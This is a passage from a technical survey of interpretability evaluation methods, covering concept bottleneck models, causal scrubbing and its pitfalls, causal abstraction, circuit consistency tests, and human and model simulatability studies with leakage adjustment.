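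Havasi and colleagues had better results with hard models. They added up to 100 unnamed yes-or-no units, and interventions on the named concepts remained almost as effective as in a model with the complete list. Users can also make predictions without the side channel, at the price of lower accuracy. To measure how much the named concepts leave out, Havasi and colleagues compute a completeness score:

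C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x)

This ratio is the information the concepts give about the answer, divided by the information the concepts and the input together give about it. When the ratio is 1, the concepts contain everything in the input that helps with the task, so a side channel would add no useful information.

### Adding concepts to an existing network

Training a new model for every list of concepts is expensive, and few datasets have the necessary annotations. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, kept an existing image network as it was and replaced only its final step. To find a direction for "stripes", they collected 50 pairs of images with and without stripes and trained a linear classifier to separate the network's activations. If h is the activation vector for a new image and vᵢ is the direction for concept i, the concept's value is

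⟨h, vᵢ⟩ / ‖vᵢ‖²

A weighted sum of these values then gives the answer. A second version adds a side channel that predicts directly from h and makes up for whatever the concepts miss.

| Task | Original network | Concepts only | Concepts and side channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 objects, 170 concepts (accuracy) | 70.1% | 52.0% | 68.0% |
| Bird species, 112 concepts (accuracy) | 61.2% | 58.8% | 61.0% |
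| Skin lesions, 8 concepts (AUC) | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 |

Eight concepts that dermatologists use were nearly enough to separate malignant from benign lesions. For the everyday objects in CIFAR-100, using 170 concepts lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points, and using 527 concepts with directions taken from text still lowered it by 10.

This comes closer to the substitution test than Koh and colleagues' models do, because the network had learned its features before anyone chose the concepts. But each concept's value is computed from the network's own activations, so nobody has to predict it from the word "stripes". The values are also continuous and may leak task information beyond the concept itself. A useful control would replace the concepts with the same number of random directions, since Mahinpei and colleagues found that even random concepts carry task information. If the random directions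 did nearly as well, little of the performance could be attributed to the concepts' names.

People can edit such a model as a whole by changing how much weight a concept has in the answer. In a user study, these edits improved accuracy on new kinds of images without retraining. However, the side channel can still respond to the same thing after a concept's weight is deleted. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* notes that this kind of connection preserves performance "at the cost of reduced faithfulness" to the bottleneck.

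*Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Das and colleagues, 2023) removed the need for annotated images too. GPT-3 writes the list of concepts, and the image-and-text model CLIP estimates how well each concept fits each training image. A new layer learns to reproduce those estimates from the network's activations. The design needs no side channel, but its concept values are continuous, so leakage remains possible. A person can still replace a value by hand, but without human annotations nobody can check how often the model's values match people's judgments.

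### Concept bottlenecks in language models

For text classification, the concepts can be statements such as "the food is overpriced". In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT write between 208 and 476 concepts for each of four datasets. A model that compares the meanings of sentences then scored how well each concept fitted each text. A new layer in the language model learned to predict these scores, and a weighted sum of the layer's units gave the label. Without a side channel, the model's accuracy was within about half a percentage point of an ordinary fine-tuned model's on every dataset.

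This result is less impressive because one training step leaked the label into the concept targets. ChatGPT had written the concepts separately for each label, and the researchers set a concept's target to zero whenever the text's label differed from the concept's. A negative review that praises the cooking therefore has a target of zero for "amazing flavors". Zeroing these targets raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points on average, but it also taught the concept units to indicate the label.

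People still found the concepts meaningful. On average, they rated how well a concept matched the texts that activated it most at 4.1 out of 5. When Sun and colleagues removed the concept "overpriced" from a model for restaurant reviews, the model's classification of 2,726 reviews changed from negative to positive. Another language model judged that 79% of these reviews complained about prices. In the other 21%, the unit may have been responding to general displeasure.

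Generating text from a list of concepts alone is much harder. Sun and colleagues' version for text generation has only a handful of concepts, such as the four news topics world, sport, business and technology. A layer of unnamed units alongside the concepts carries everything else the model needs to choose the next word. To stop these units from also carrying the topic, the researchers trained a small classifier to predict the topic from them, and trained the units to make the classifier fail.

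The extra training greatly improved steering, in which a person sets one concept to a very high value and the others to zero. The model wrote about the chosen news topic 85% of the time with this training and 52% of the time without it. On a dataset with 14 topics, the figure rose from 21% to 76%. A person can control a few broad properties of the text despite such a side channel, but it leaves nearly all of the writing unexplained.

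Steering scores also need a check on text quality. *The Illusion of Control* (2026) exactly reproduced Sun and colleagues' score of 0.95 for steering reviews towards positive or negative. But it also found that the same scoring model gave 0.916 to badly degraded text from another method, because the model tended to classify such text as positive.

Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, used a bottleneck to study an existing language model, Llama 3.1 8B, without changing it. An encoder reads Llama's activations and keeps the 16 strongest of 32,768 learned concepts at each token. A second language model, the decoder, uses only these concepts to answer questions about what Llama is doing. The concepts get their names after training, from the same kind of automatic explanation used for SAE latents.

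The decoder receives the concepts as vectors, without their descriptions, so it can use them in ways that the descriptions don't suggest. In one example, it had to determine whether Llama assumed that a user was male, and the relevant concepts had descriptions about the names "Jeff" and "Luis". When Llama refused harmful requests, the decoder attributed the refusal to legal liability about half the time, and in 48 of 50 cases an active concept had a description that mentioned legal contexts. The same description also mentioned full stops, so the concept might be active on many harmless requests too.

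The decoder has no side channel in normal use, which limits what it can report. For one complicated way of tricking Llama into giving dangerous instructions, removing the bottleneck more than tripled how often the decoder recognised the harmful request. People can use the concept list to check the decoder's answers. Editing a concept would change only what the decoder reports, because Llama itself doesn't run on the concepts.

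Some recent models do not use a fixed list of named concepts. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) learns its concept dimensions during training and exposes them at several layers of a text classifier. Designers therefore do not have to choose concepts in advance, but a person cannot supply a value for a dimension until someone has worked out what it means.

The largest attempt so far is a language model with eight billion parameters, which the company Guide Labs released in February 2026. According to Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), it trained on 1.35 trillion tokens with the concepts in place from the start. Just before the model chooses a token, it rebuilds its activation vector as

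h′ = Σ aₖeₖ + Σ bₘuₘ + r

The first sum covers about 33,000 concepts that have names and training labels. The second covers about 100,000 that the model learns without labels, and r is a remainder. The final step is linear, so concept k contributes exactly aₖ⟨w, eₖ⟩ to the score of a token with output weights w. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Guide Labs reports that the model came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar open models that used 2 to 16 times as much compute. The penalty for adding concepts did not grow with scale, and larger models relied more on the concepts and less on the remainder.

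That is a considerable engineering achievement, and it shows that a bottleneck need not ruin a general language model. But knowing a unit's exact contribution doesn't guarantee that its value means what its name suggests, and the discovered concepts and the remainder are both side channels. People can amplify or suppress a named concept while the model writes, for example to steer its response to a neutral prompt towards a chosen subject. Correcting a concept's value, as a radiologist might correct the value for a bone spur, is harder because the training labels, as Guide Labs explains, apply to whole chunks of text and mark only concepts that are present. They therefore provide no true value for a concept at a particular token.

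### Why these results don't carry over to ordinary networks

A bottleneck model uses human concepts because it was trained to. Koh and colleagues tested whether ordinary networks learn the same concepts without that training. They took networks trained only on the final task and trained linear classifiers to predict the concepts from their activations. The classifiers got 9.3% of the bird attributes wrong, compared with about 3.4% for a bottleneck model. The concepts in the X-ray task were also clearly harder to recover from the ordinary network.

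The bottleneck can also change what a model relies on. Koh and colleagues pasted birds onto new backgrounds so that each species always appeared on one kind of background in training and on another in the test. The ordinary network misidentified 63% of the test birds and the joint bottleneck model 48%, presumably because birds with the same wing colour had appeared against many backgrounds in training, which made background a poor guide to wing colour. An accurate description of the bottleneck model would therefore fit the ordinary network poorly, even though both learned from the same photographs.

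Designers of a bottleneck can also drop concepts that are hard to predict. Koh and colleagues began with 18 X-ray concepts and removed eight that were absent from at least 95% of the images, because there were too few examples to learn from and including them made the predicted grades less accurate. The same rule would have discarded most of the latents in Paulo and Belrose's transcoder. Someone explaining an existing network has to describe its rare features too.

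The choice of concepts matters even when the same language model applies them. Llama 3 8B, the simulator that did so badly on Pythia, also labelled concepts for a text classifier that Sun and colleagues built for comparison. That classifier was right on 90% to 98% of texts, depending on the dataset. Its concepts were easy for a language model to recognise in a text, and its final layer had learned from concept labels of that kind.

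Experimenters could make the substitution test easier in the same way, by retraining Pythia's later layers on Llama's ratings. The loss would probably fall a good deal. But the later layers could learn to use any information the ratings held about the text, regardless of what the explanations contained, and the result would apply to a new model instead of Pythia.

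## Causal scrubbing and related replacement tests

Retraining Pythia to suit its explanations would change the network they describe, whereas causal scrubbing leaves a network's weights unchanged. It also needs no simulator, because it replaces each activation with one that the network computed on a different input. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, introduced the method in *Causal Scrubbing* in 2022. Until then, researchers had mostly designed a new check for each claim about a network, and the group wanted one procedure that would work for nearly all such claims.

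Causal scrubbing tests an explanation of a neural network by swapping activations that the explanation implies are interchangeable. For example, if a component matters only because it detects whether a number is greater than 3, its activation on 5 should work just as well when the number is 8. The method makes all such swaps at once and measures how much the network's average loss changes.

### What a hypothesis contains

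Researchers start from a behaviour, which they write as the average of a function f(x) over a dataset. Usually f is the network's loss. A hypothesis about the behaviour has three parts:

- a graph G of the network's computation, in which each node is a component such as an attention head
- a simpler graph I, in which each node is a step that people can follow
- a map c from each node of I to a node of G

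If one step feeds another in I, the matching components must be connected in G. Components with no counterpart in I are unimportant under the hypothesis. Researchers may redraw G, for example by splitting an activation into two terms, as long as the outputs on the dataset stay the same.

The map c implies only that if two inputs give a component's step the same value, the component's activations on those inputs are interchangeable. It doesn't specify how the component encodes that value.

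*Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues), an earlier write-up by the same group, uses a tiny network as an example. The network receives three numbers, z₁, z₂ and z₃. Components A, B and C each read all three, and component D combines their results into a true-or-false answer. The hypothesis is that A tests whether z₁ > 3, B tests whether z₂ > 3, D tests whether at least one of these is true, and C and z₃ don't matter.

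### The algorithm

1. Draw a reference input at random from the dataset and keep its correct label.
2. Start at the output and list the components that feed it directly.
3. For each component that matches a step in I, work out the step's value on the reference input. Then draw a new input at random from all those that give the step the same value.
4. For the unimportant components, draw one random input from the whole dataset and use their activations on it.
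5. Return to step 2 for each important component, with that component in place of the output and its newly drawn input as the reference. Stop on reaching the network's inputs.
6. Run the network forward on this mixture of inputs and compute the loss against the label from step 1.
7. Repeat for many reference inputs and average the losses.

Suppose the reference input is (5, 6, 7), labelled "true". D's step has the value "true", so the algorithm draws another input with that value, say (8, 0, 4). C is unimportant and gets its activation from a random input, (1, 2, 9). On (8, 0, 4), A's step is true and B's is false. The algorithm therefore draws an input with z₁ > 3 for A, say (6, 1, 2), and one with z₂ ≤ 3 for B, say (2, 3, 5). A runs on z₁ = 6 and B on z₂ = 3, and each gets its other two numbers from unrelated inputs. If the hypothesis is right, D still outputs "true".

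A component that feeds several others can run on a different input for each of them. This makes the test demanding, but also slow, because in the worst case the number of paths grows exponentially with the size of I.

To express the result as a percentage, the researchers compute

loss recovered = (shuffled loss − scrubbed loss) / (shuffled loss − original loss)

This resembles the score for SAEs, but the baseline is the loss when the network's answers are paired with labels from random other inputs. The network is often confidently wrong about these shuffled labels, so the baseline loss is higher than the loss from a sensible guess made without any information. The researchers chose this baseline because they wanted to explain why the network makes its particular guesses. The score can be negative or exceed 100%.

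The next table gives the scores of some wrong hypotheses about the tiny network. These scores apply when each input is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 9, the network always answers correctly, and the loss is the share of wrong answers.

| Hypothesis | Wrong answers after scrubbing | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The correct one | 0% | 100% |
| Correct except that A tests z₁ > 4 | 6.4% | 76% |
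| D depends only on A | 19.2% | 29% |
| Nothing matters | 26.9% | 0% |

The score ranks the hypotheses sensibly, but its values are hard to interpret. A program that always answered "true" would be wrong only 16% of the time, so the scrubbed network, at 29% recovered, does worse than a program that ignores its input.

### Why the replacements are real activations

Causal scrubbing uses resampling even for unimportant components, replacing their activations with ones from another input instead of zero or the average. An unimportant component is usually one that carries no information relevant to the task, but later layers may still depend on its activations being of the usual kind. Resampling keeps the usual range of values and removes only their connection with the current input.

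Average ablation may replace a component's activation with a value that never occurs. If the activation is always close to +1 or −1 but averages 0, nothing in training determined how the later layers respond to 0. If they happen to produce larger numbers, average ablation will seem to help on data where the network guesses too low and to do harm where it guesses too high, even if the component is irrelevant to both.

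Resampling also preserves variation in a component's values. Replacing them with a constant can make a network look more robust than it is, for example if it has learned to use a backup component whenever the main one is inactive. A misleading value from another input doesn't trigger the backup, so it shows that the network relies on the main component.

### The parenthesis checker

Redwood Research first applied the method to a small transformer that it had already studied with other methods. The network classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced, like "(()())", or unbalanced. It has three layers with two attention heads each. On random strings, its accuracy is 99.99% and its loss is 0.0003. Shuffling the labels raises the loss to 4.30.

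A string is balanced if it has as many "(" as ")" and if the opening parentheses never outnumber the closing ones when counted from right to left, the direction this network uses. The researchers thought that heads 1.0 and 2.0 compared the two counts and that head 2.1 (head 1 of layer 2, counting from zero) checked the nesting. They then added claims about how these heads get their information.

| Hypothesis | Loss recovered |
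|---|---|
| Heads 1.0 and 2.0 compare the counts, head 2.1 checks the nesting | 88% |
| Heads 1.0 and 2.0 also check that the string starts with "(" | 93% |
| The 93% hypothesis, plus how heads 1.0 and 2.0 get their information | 88% |
| The 93% hypothesis, plus how head 2.1 gets its information | 77% |
| The same, with a corrected account of the nesting check | 84% |
| All the claims together | 72% |

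The increase from 88% to 93% came from strings such as ")(()", which have equal counts but start with the wrong parenthesis. One could not tell from the score of 88% that a check was missing. The score of 77% led to another correction. The hypothesis assumed that an earlier head, 0.0, measures the proportion of opening parentheses from the current position to the end of the string, but this head also gives some weight to the part of the string before that position. Allowing for this raised the score to 84%.

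The full hypothesis scores lowest partly because it allows the most swaps, combining up to 51 inputs in one run. Head 2.1 checks every position for a failure, and the test draws a separate input for each position. So one input wrongly classed as passing under the hypothesis is enough to make the network output "unbalanced".

A score of 72% recovered corresponds to a loss of 1.22. A program that ignored the string and always gave a 26% chance of "balanced", the true share in the data, would have a lower loss of 0.57. The researchers pointed this out in a comment and said they probably should have included the comparison in the original article. They still considered the explanation meaningful, because the scrubbed network still assigns almost all the probability to one answer, so each mistake adds a lot to the loss. They expected that adjusting the network's confidence would bring its loss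 well below the constant program's. That is plausible, since simulated latents also did much worse without calibration, but the researchers didn't report trying it.

### Induction heads

Induction heads are attention heads that continue repeated text. If a text contains "Mr. Dursley" and later "Mrs. Durs", an induction head looks back to what followed "urs" the first time and makes "ley" more likely. The Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's series of interpretability articles, attributes this to two heads in successive layers. The earlier head copies information about each token to the next token's position, so the position of "ley" also records that "urs" came before it. The induction head then looks for a position where the recorded preceding token matches the current token.

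An attention head compares a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each earlier token, and copies a value vector from the tokens that match. In the standard account of induction heads, the query and the value depend only on the tokens themselves, and the key depends only on the earlier "previous-token" head.

*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tests this account on a model with two attention layers and no MLPs. It uses only positions whose current token is one after which repetition tends to help. The loss rose from 0.160 to 0.213 when the induction heads received an unrelated text. The percentages here give the share of this increase that a hypothesis avoids, so the baseline is the unrelated text rather than the shuffled labels used in the parenthesis experiment.

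| Hypothesis | Query | Key | Value | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Other first-layer heads contribute, through their average attention | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Query and key also use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| The previous-token head and three heads that attend to repeated tokens run unaltered | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| The three heads act as if they attended only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
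| Exceptions for the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The standard account did worst on the query. Other first-layer heads also change the current token's representation, and the induction heads apparently use the result. Including the last three tokens helped, probably because the heads respond more strongly when two tokens in a row match, as "D" and "urs" both do in the example.

Some of the remaining damage came from how the hypothesis treated attention. Three first-layer heads attend to every earlier copy of the current token. Because all copies have the same embedding, these heads produce nearly the same output as if they attended to the current token alone. But the test had been taking their attention patterns from an unrelated text, where the copies are in different places. Letting the heads run unaltered gave the best score, 91%, but the researchers preferred the hypothesis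 that scored 86%, because it makes a more specific claim about what the heads do. The last few points came from places where the previous-token head attends to a different token, such as after "a" or a curly quotation mark.

In every row, the combined score is within two percentage points of the product of the three separate scores. For the standard account, the product is 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 = 0.36, and the measured score is 0.35. If this pattern held for larger explanations, one with 20 parts that each recovered 95% would recover only 36% as a whole, so an explanation of an entire network would need extremely accurate parts.

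The final figure of 89% is also limited evidence of understanding. In these experiments, graph I was the network's own graph without the connections that the researchers considered unimportant, and each remaining node stood for itself. The result identifies the paths that matter for induction but does not describe in human terms what information they carry.

### How scrubbing differs from simulating features

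Causal scrubbing avoids the main cause of failure in the tests with simulated latents. It doesn't require predicting 32,768 values per token, and the replacements need no rescaling because they are real activations. But researchers need a rule for deciding which inputs are equivalent, and a program, a person or a language model must be able to apply it to the whole dataset.

The "don't stop" neuron has a value of 10 at only ten of the 100 places where "stop" occurs. The explanation "the word 'stop'" treats all 100 places as equivalent, so scrubbing swaps activations among them. About nine of the ten active places then get a zero, and about nine of the other 90 get a 10. The squared error is only 10% lower than if activations were swapped at random among all tokens. Scrubbing therefore shows that the explanation is too vague, without anyone having to predict the neuron's values.

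Scrubbing can also test much more than one layer at a time, because a hypothesis can run from the network's input to its output.

Continuous features are a problem for scrubbing, because it accepts only exact matches. If a component represents a proportion, an input with 0.50 can't replace one with 0.51. For the parenthesis checker, the researchers got round this by predicting an activation. They had found that head 0.0's output is roughly

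p·u + (1 − p)·v

where p is the proportion of opening parentheses and u and v are fixed vectors for "(" and ")". Since u and v point in almost exactly opposite directions, this is close to

φ(p) = (2p − 1)(u − v)/2

They split the head's output into φ(p) and a remainder, then replaced the remainder with one from an unrelated input. The loss hardly changed. The formula predicted an activation accurately enough for the network to run on the prediction, which Llama could not do for Pythia. But the task was far easier, because the formula covered one head of a tiny network and one simple quantity.

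### Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

Researchers at Stanford independently developed a similar approach. According to the Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*, they used an early version in 2020 to study how transformers handle negation and relations between word meanings. They compare a network with a simpler program whose steps match some of the network's components. In an interchange intervention, they run both on a base input, but replace one component's activation and the matching value in the program with the values computed from a second input. If the program describes the network correctly, the two outputs should agree.

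Suppose the tiny network's base input is (1, 2, 7), for which the answer is "false", and the experimenter replaces A's activation with its activation from (5, 0, 4). In the program, A's step becomes true and the answer changes to "true", so the network's answer should change too. Causal scrubbing would never make this swap, because A's step has different values on the two inputs. The experiment that replaced a neuron's value in GPT-2 XL with its value from a prompt about the year 2000 was also an interchange intervention.

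Causal abstraction is the theory behind this test. Let τ be a map that translates the network's activations into the program's values. The program is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i,

F_program(τ(i)) = τ(F_network(i))

where F gives all the values that result from a run with that intervention. Changing the network and then translating the result has to give the same values as translating the change and running the program. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, present this as a common foundation for mechanistic interpretability, and treat causal scrubbing as one of its special cases.

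Instead of writing down τ, experimenters usually measure how often the network's output matches the program's over many random interventions. This score is called interchange intervention accuracy. Even a perfect score doesn't establish a causal abstraction, because the program could contain steps that don't exist in the network and never affect the output.

| Test | Source of the replacement | What people have to supply |
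|---|---|---|
| Simulated features | A simulator's prediction | A description of when each latent is active |
| Causal scrubbing | The network, on an equivalent input | A rule for which inputs are equivalent at each step |
| Interchange intervention | The network, on any second input | A program that predicts the new output |

Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev (2023), in *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods*, show that each method accepts some hypotheses that another rejects. The most extreme example is a hypothesis in which every step just passes on the entire input. Under this hypothesis no two different inputs are equivalent, so causal scrubbing makes no swaps and gives it a perfect score. Interchange interventions would reveal the problem, because the program would behave as if the second input had replaced the first, while the network would have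 only one altered component. Causal scrubbing can also be stricter than interchange interventions, because it gives each path its own inputs and so creates mixtures that ordinary interventions can't.

The Stanford group also trains networks to match a chosen program under interchange interventions. The explanation fits these networks because of that training, as with concept bottlenecks.

### Wrong hypotheses that pass

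Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, tested the method on small artificial programs whose correct explanation they knew. One program added four digits in a fixed order, and they tried all 24 orders as hypotheses. The correct order, and the equivalent one with the first two digits swapped, had an error of about zero. The other orders had larger errors the more intermediate sums they got wrong. The method evidently works as intended when the network performs its task perfectly.

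Causal scrubbing can give a false hypothesis a perfect score when the network makes mistakes. Suppose a network should output 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1, but always outputs the first bit. It is wrong on half of the four possible inputs. To test the false hypothesis that the network outputs the second bit, scrubbing keeps the second bit and draws the first at random. The output is then random and still wrong half the time, so the hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss.

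The same can happen to a network that does better than chance. Another program added up a list of numbers and gave an answer that was 2 too high. The last number was always +1 or −1, and the false hypothesis was that it didn't matter. Randomly swapping the last number left the error at 2 in half the cases, lowered it to 0 in a quarter and raised it to 4 in a quarter, so the average error was still 2.

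Scheurer and colleagues recommend comparing the loss on each input separately, which reveals both mistakes. They report that Redwood Research had also started looking at individual inputs. Commenters on their post suggested comparing the scrubbed outputs directly with the original ones. One of the method's developers replied that researchers sometimes want to explain only an average, such as why a model does well on test data. A stricter measure would penalise an explanation for leaving out random noise. This defence is fair if only the average matters, but the average can't show whether people understand what the network does on particular inputs.

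A vague hypothesis can also pass. If one node of I stands for "sorts the list", any network that sorts correctly will pass the test, whatever method it uses. A more detailed hypothesis is easier to refute. The same developer pointed out that if the hypothesis included the separate steps of one sorting algorithm and the network used another, scrubbing would damage the network's performance.

Some hypotheses do well because they bring in information that the network doesn't have. In an example from the method's developers, a model has to guess a bit that it can't compute. In easy rounds it gets 2 points for a right answer and loses 1 for a wrong one, so it guesses. In hard rounds it gets 10 or loses 20, so it answers "I don't know", which scores 0. The two kinds of round are equally common, so its average score is 0.25. Under the false hypothesis that the model knows the right answer in hard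 rounds, scrubbing replaces half of its hard-round answers with easy-round guesses that happen to equal the right answer, and the average score rises to about 2.6. A large rise would look suspicious, but a smaller one could hide damage that the hypothesis causes elsewhere.

Splitting activations can also hide damage. In the parenthesis experiment, treating the input to head 2.1 as two separately drawn parts raised the score from 77% to 81%, and using four parts raised it to 84%. The researchers considered neither improvement justified. Independent errors partly cancel when added, which weakened the false signals of imbalance.

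The dataset limits what the test can detect. If two features always occur together in it, scrubbing can't distinguish a detector for one from a detector for the other. For example, if "stop" always followed "don't" in the dataset, the test would support the explanation "the word 'stop'" even for a detector of "don't stop". Very specific hypotheses may be impossible to test, because the dataset may have no second text to swap in, such as one with the same name at the same three positions.

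Redwood Research proposed handling many of these cases by adding an opponent, who can make the hypothesis more specific in whatever way changes the score most. In the parenthesis example, the opponent would require the test to sample the parts together, returning the score to 77%. The proposal is incomplete because the researchers couldn't yet combine two hypotheses that redraw the network in incompatible ways.

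A few months after publication, Buck Shlegeris, one of the developers, admitted being confused about what the percentages mean. A score of 95% would have suggested that an explanation was basically correct, but a lower score could mean anything from a few missing details to a useless explanation. Shlegeris proposed judging explanations by what people can do with them, such as constructing inputs on which the network fails. In a later review, Shlegeris called the negative results the work's main contribution. Those results were part of why the group stopped working on interpretability, and Shlegeris doubted that anyone had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a network larger than a toy model. Another commenter replied that others had used the method with some success on small models, including networks for modular arithmetic.

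### How consistent and specific circuits are

Most work on circuits now starts with an automatic search for the components that matter. This gives a hypothesis about where a computation happens, but not about what each part computes. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) provides statistical tests of whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to it, and whether it contains anything unnecessary. In two of the six published circuits tested, the researchers could remove 20% of the connections with little effect.

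*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* also tests whether a model uses the same circuit for every example of a task and whether it uses different circuits for different tasks. It covers six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice science questions, and five models with two to four billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples per task, two search methods ranked the model's parts by their estimated effect on the answer, and the top 10% counted as that example's circuit. A task's circuit consisted of the parts that appeared in at least half of its examples' circuits.

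| Parts ranked | Search method | Median share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLPs | EAP-IG | 88.6% |
| Attention heads and MLPs | RelP | 78.4% |
| Single neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% |
| Single neurons | RelP | 4.5% |

Circuits made of whole heads and MLPs are consistent, but they aren't specific to a task. With EAP-IG, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. With RelP, the difference was 5.4 points. The circuits of different tasks consist largely of the same MLPs, which the models seem to need for everything. Circuits of single neurons are much more specific, but few neurons recur from one example to the next. In preliminary results, circuits made of learned features, like those of SAEs and transcoders, didn't combine consistency and specificity any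 better.

This is discouraging for any test that assigns each step of an explanation to a fixed part of the network. A hypothesis about whole MLPs may be too coarse to explain addition in particular, while one about neurons may hold only for some sums. But part of the inconsistency could come from the search methods. The circuits of heads and MLPs that the two methods found for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical. The circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56, so the choice of method mattered more than the choice of task.

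Even careful manual work can end in disagreement. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, cite two research groups that explained the same model on the same algorithmic task with mechanisms that can't both be right, although each explanation had looked valid. They argue that researchers need agreed criteria for choosing between explanations, and recommend more attention to simplicity. One of their criteria is that an explanation should be hard to vary. Writing Acc(E) for the probability that explanation E gives to the observed data and k(E) for its complexity, they look for an explanation that no small change can improve on the measure

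log Acc(E) − k(E)

Causal scrubbing does not penalize complex explanations. In the induction experiment, a list of exceptions for articles, quotation marks, full stops and the word "to" raised the score from 86% to 89%, and a longer list would presumably have raised it further. Under Ayonrinde and Jaburi's criterion, each exception would have to improve the fit by more than it adds to the length of the explanation.

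## Predicting a model's outputs instead of its activations

Unlike causal scrubbing, simulatability studies leave the network alone and test the people or models observing it. A model is simulatable if an observer can predict what it will do on new inputs, and an explanation is useful if it makes those predictions more accurate. The basic score is

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

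In forward simulation, the observer sees a new input and predicts the model's output, such as whether a film-review classifier will label a new review positive. In counterfactual simulation, the observer sees an input, the model's output and an explanation of that output, then predicts the model's output for an edited version of the input. For example, the observer might predict whether the classifier will still label a review positive after someone replaces "funny" with "dull".

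### When explanations helped people

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) ran both tests with undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One network classified excerpts from film reviews, and another predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the network's predictions, then predicted its output on 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations added and predicted the network's outputs on the same new inputs again.

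The new inputs had no explanations, so no explanation could reveal their answers. Hase and Bansal also balanced the network's correct and incorrect predictions, because otherwise a student could do well just by classifying the reviews correctly.

They compared five kinds of explanation. LIME estimates how much each word or fact pushed the prediction up or down. Anchor gives an if-then rule that nearly always leads to the same prediction. The prototype method shows the most similar training example, and the decision boundary method shows a series of edits that reverses the prediction. The fifth combines the other four. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with the same responses grouped first by data and then by type of test.

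| | Reviews | Income records | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Combination | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only LIME on the income records and prototypes in the counterfactual test produced statistically significant changes. Even if no explanation had any effect, about one in 20 such comparisons would reach significance by chance. The margins of error were also around nine points or more, so the study could easily have missed a real gain of five points. Any gain also includes whatever the students learned from seeing the same examples a second time.

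In one successful case, the network had classified "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive, and students had to predict its output on a reworded version. Three of six were right at first, and five of six were right after seeing the prototype that the network had matched to the original, another review that mixed criticism with faint praise.

Students' ratings were a poor guide to how useful the explanations were. Hase and Bansal asked them to rate from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the system had made its prediction. On the reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. The combined explanations were among the highest rated, yet they did not clearly improve accuracy.

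Colin, Fel and colleagues used a related design in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2022). People learned from examples that came with explanations, then predicted a model's output on new inputs. *ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) places both studies among those in which explanations did not reliably aid understanding.

### Explanations that give away the answer

In many experiments, observers see an explanation of the output they are predicting, and that explanation may contain the answer. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a model is asked what marathon runners who push themselves too hard are prone to. It answers "exhaustion" and explains that people who run too hard are likely to be exhausted. An observer can predict the answer from this explanation without learning why the model answered "exhaustion" rather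 than "passing out".

*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) trained small models to stand in for Hase and Bansal's students. After 1,000 training examples, these models were right 88.7% of the time without explanations and 100% of the time with LIME, while the students had reached 81.9% with LIME. The models may have scored perfectly because they received each input together with its own LIME explanation, which can include the predicted output or come close to determining it.

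Hase, Zhang and colleagues tried to correct for leakage. They trained a language model to predict outputs from the input, the explanation, or both. An explanation counts as leaking if the simulator can predict the output from it alone. For each group of explanations, leaking and non-leaking, they compute

gain = (1/n) Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)

Here n is the number of explanations in the group. The value aᵢ is 1 if the simulator predicts output i correctly from the input and the explanation, and 0 otherwise. The value bᵢ is the same for the input alone. The leakage-adjusted score is the average of the two groups' gains, weighted equally regardless of group size.

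Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak:

| Explanations | Number | Right without explanation | Right with explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 48 | 76 | +35 points |
| Non-leaking | 20 | 10 | 9 | −5 points |
| All | 100 | 58 | 85 | +27 points |

The adjustment reduces the gain from 27 points to (35 − 5)/2 = 15. The correction is only partial, because those 15 points still come entirely from explanations that give the answer away.

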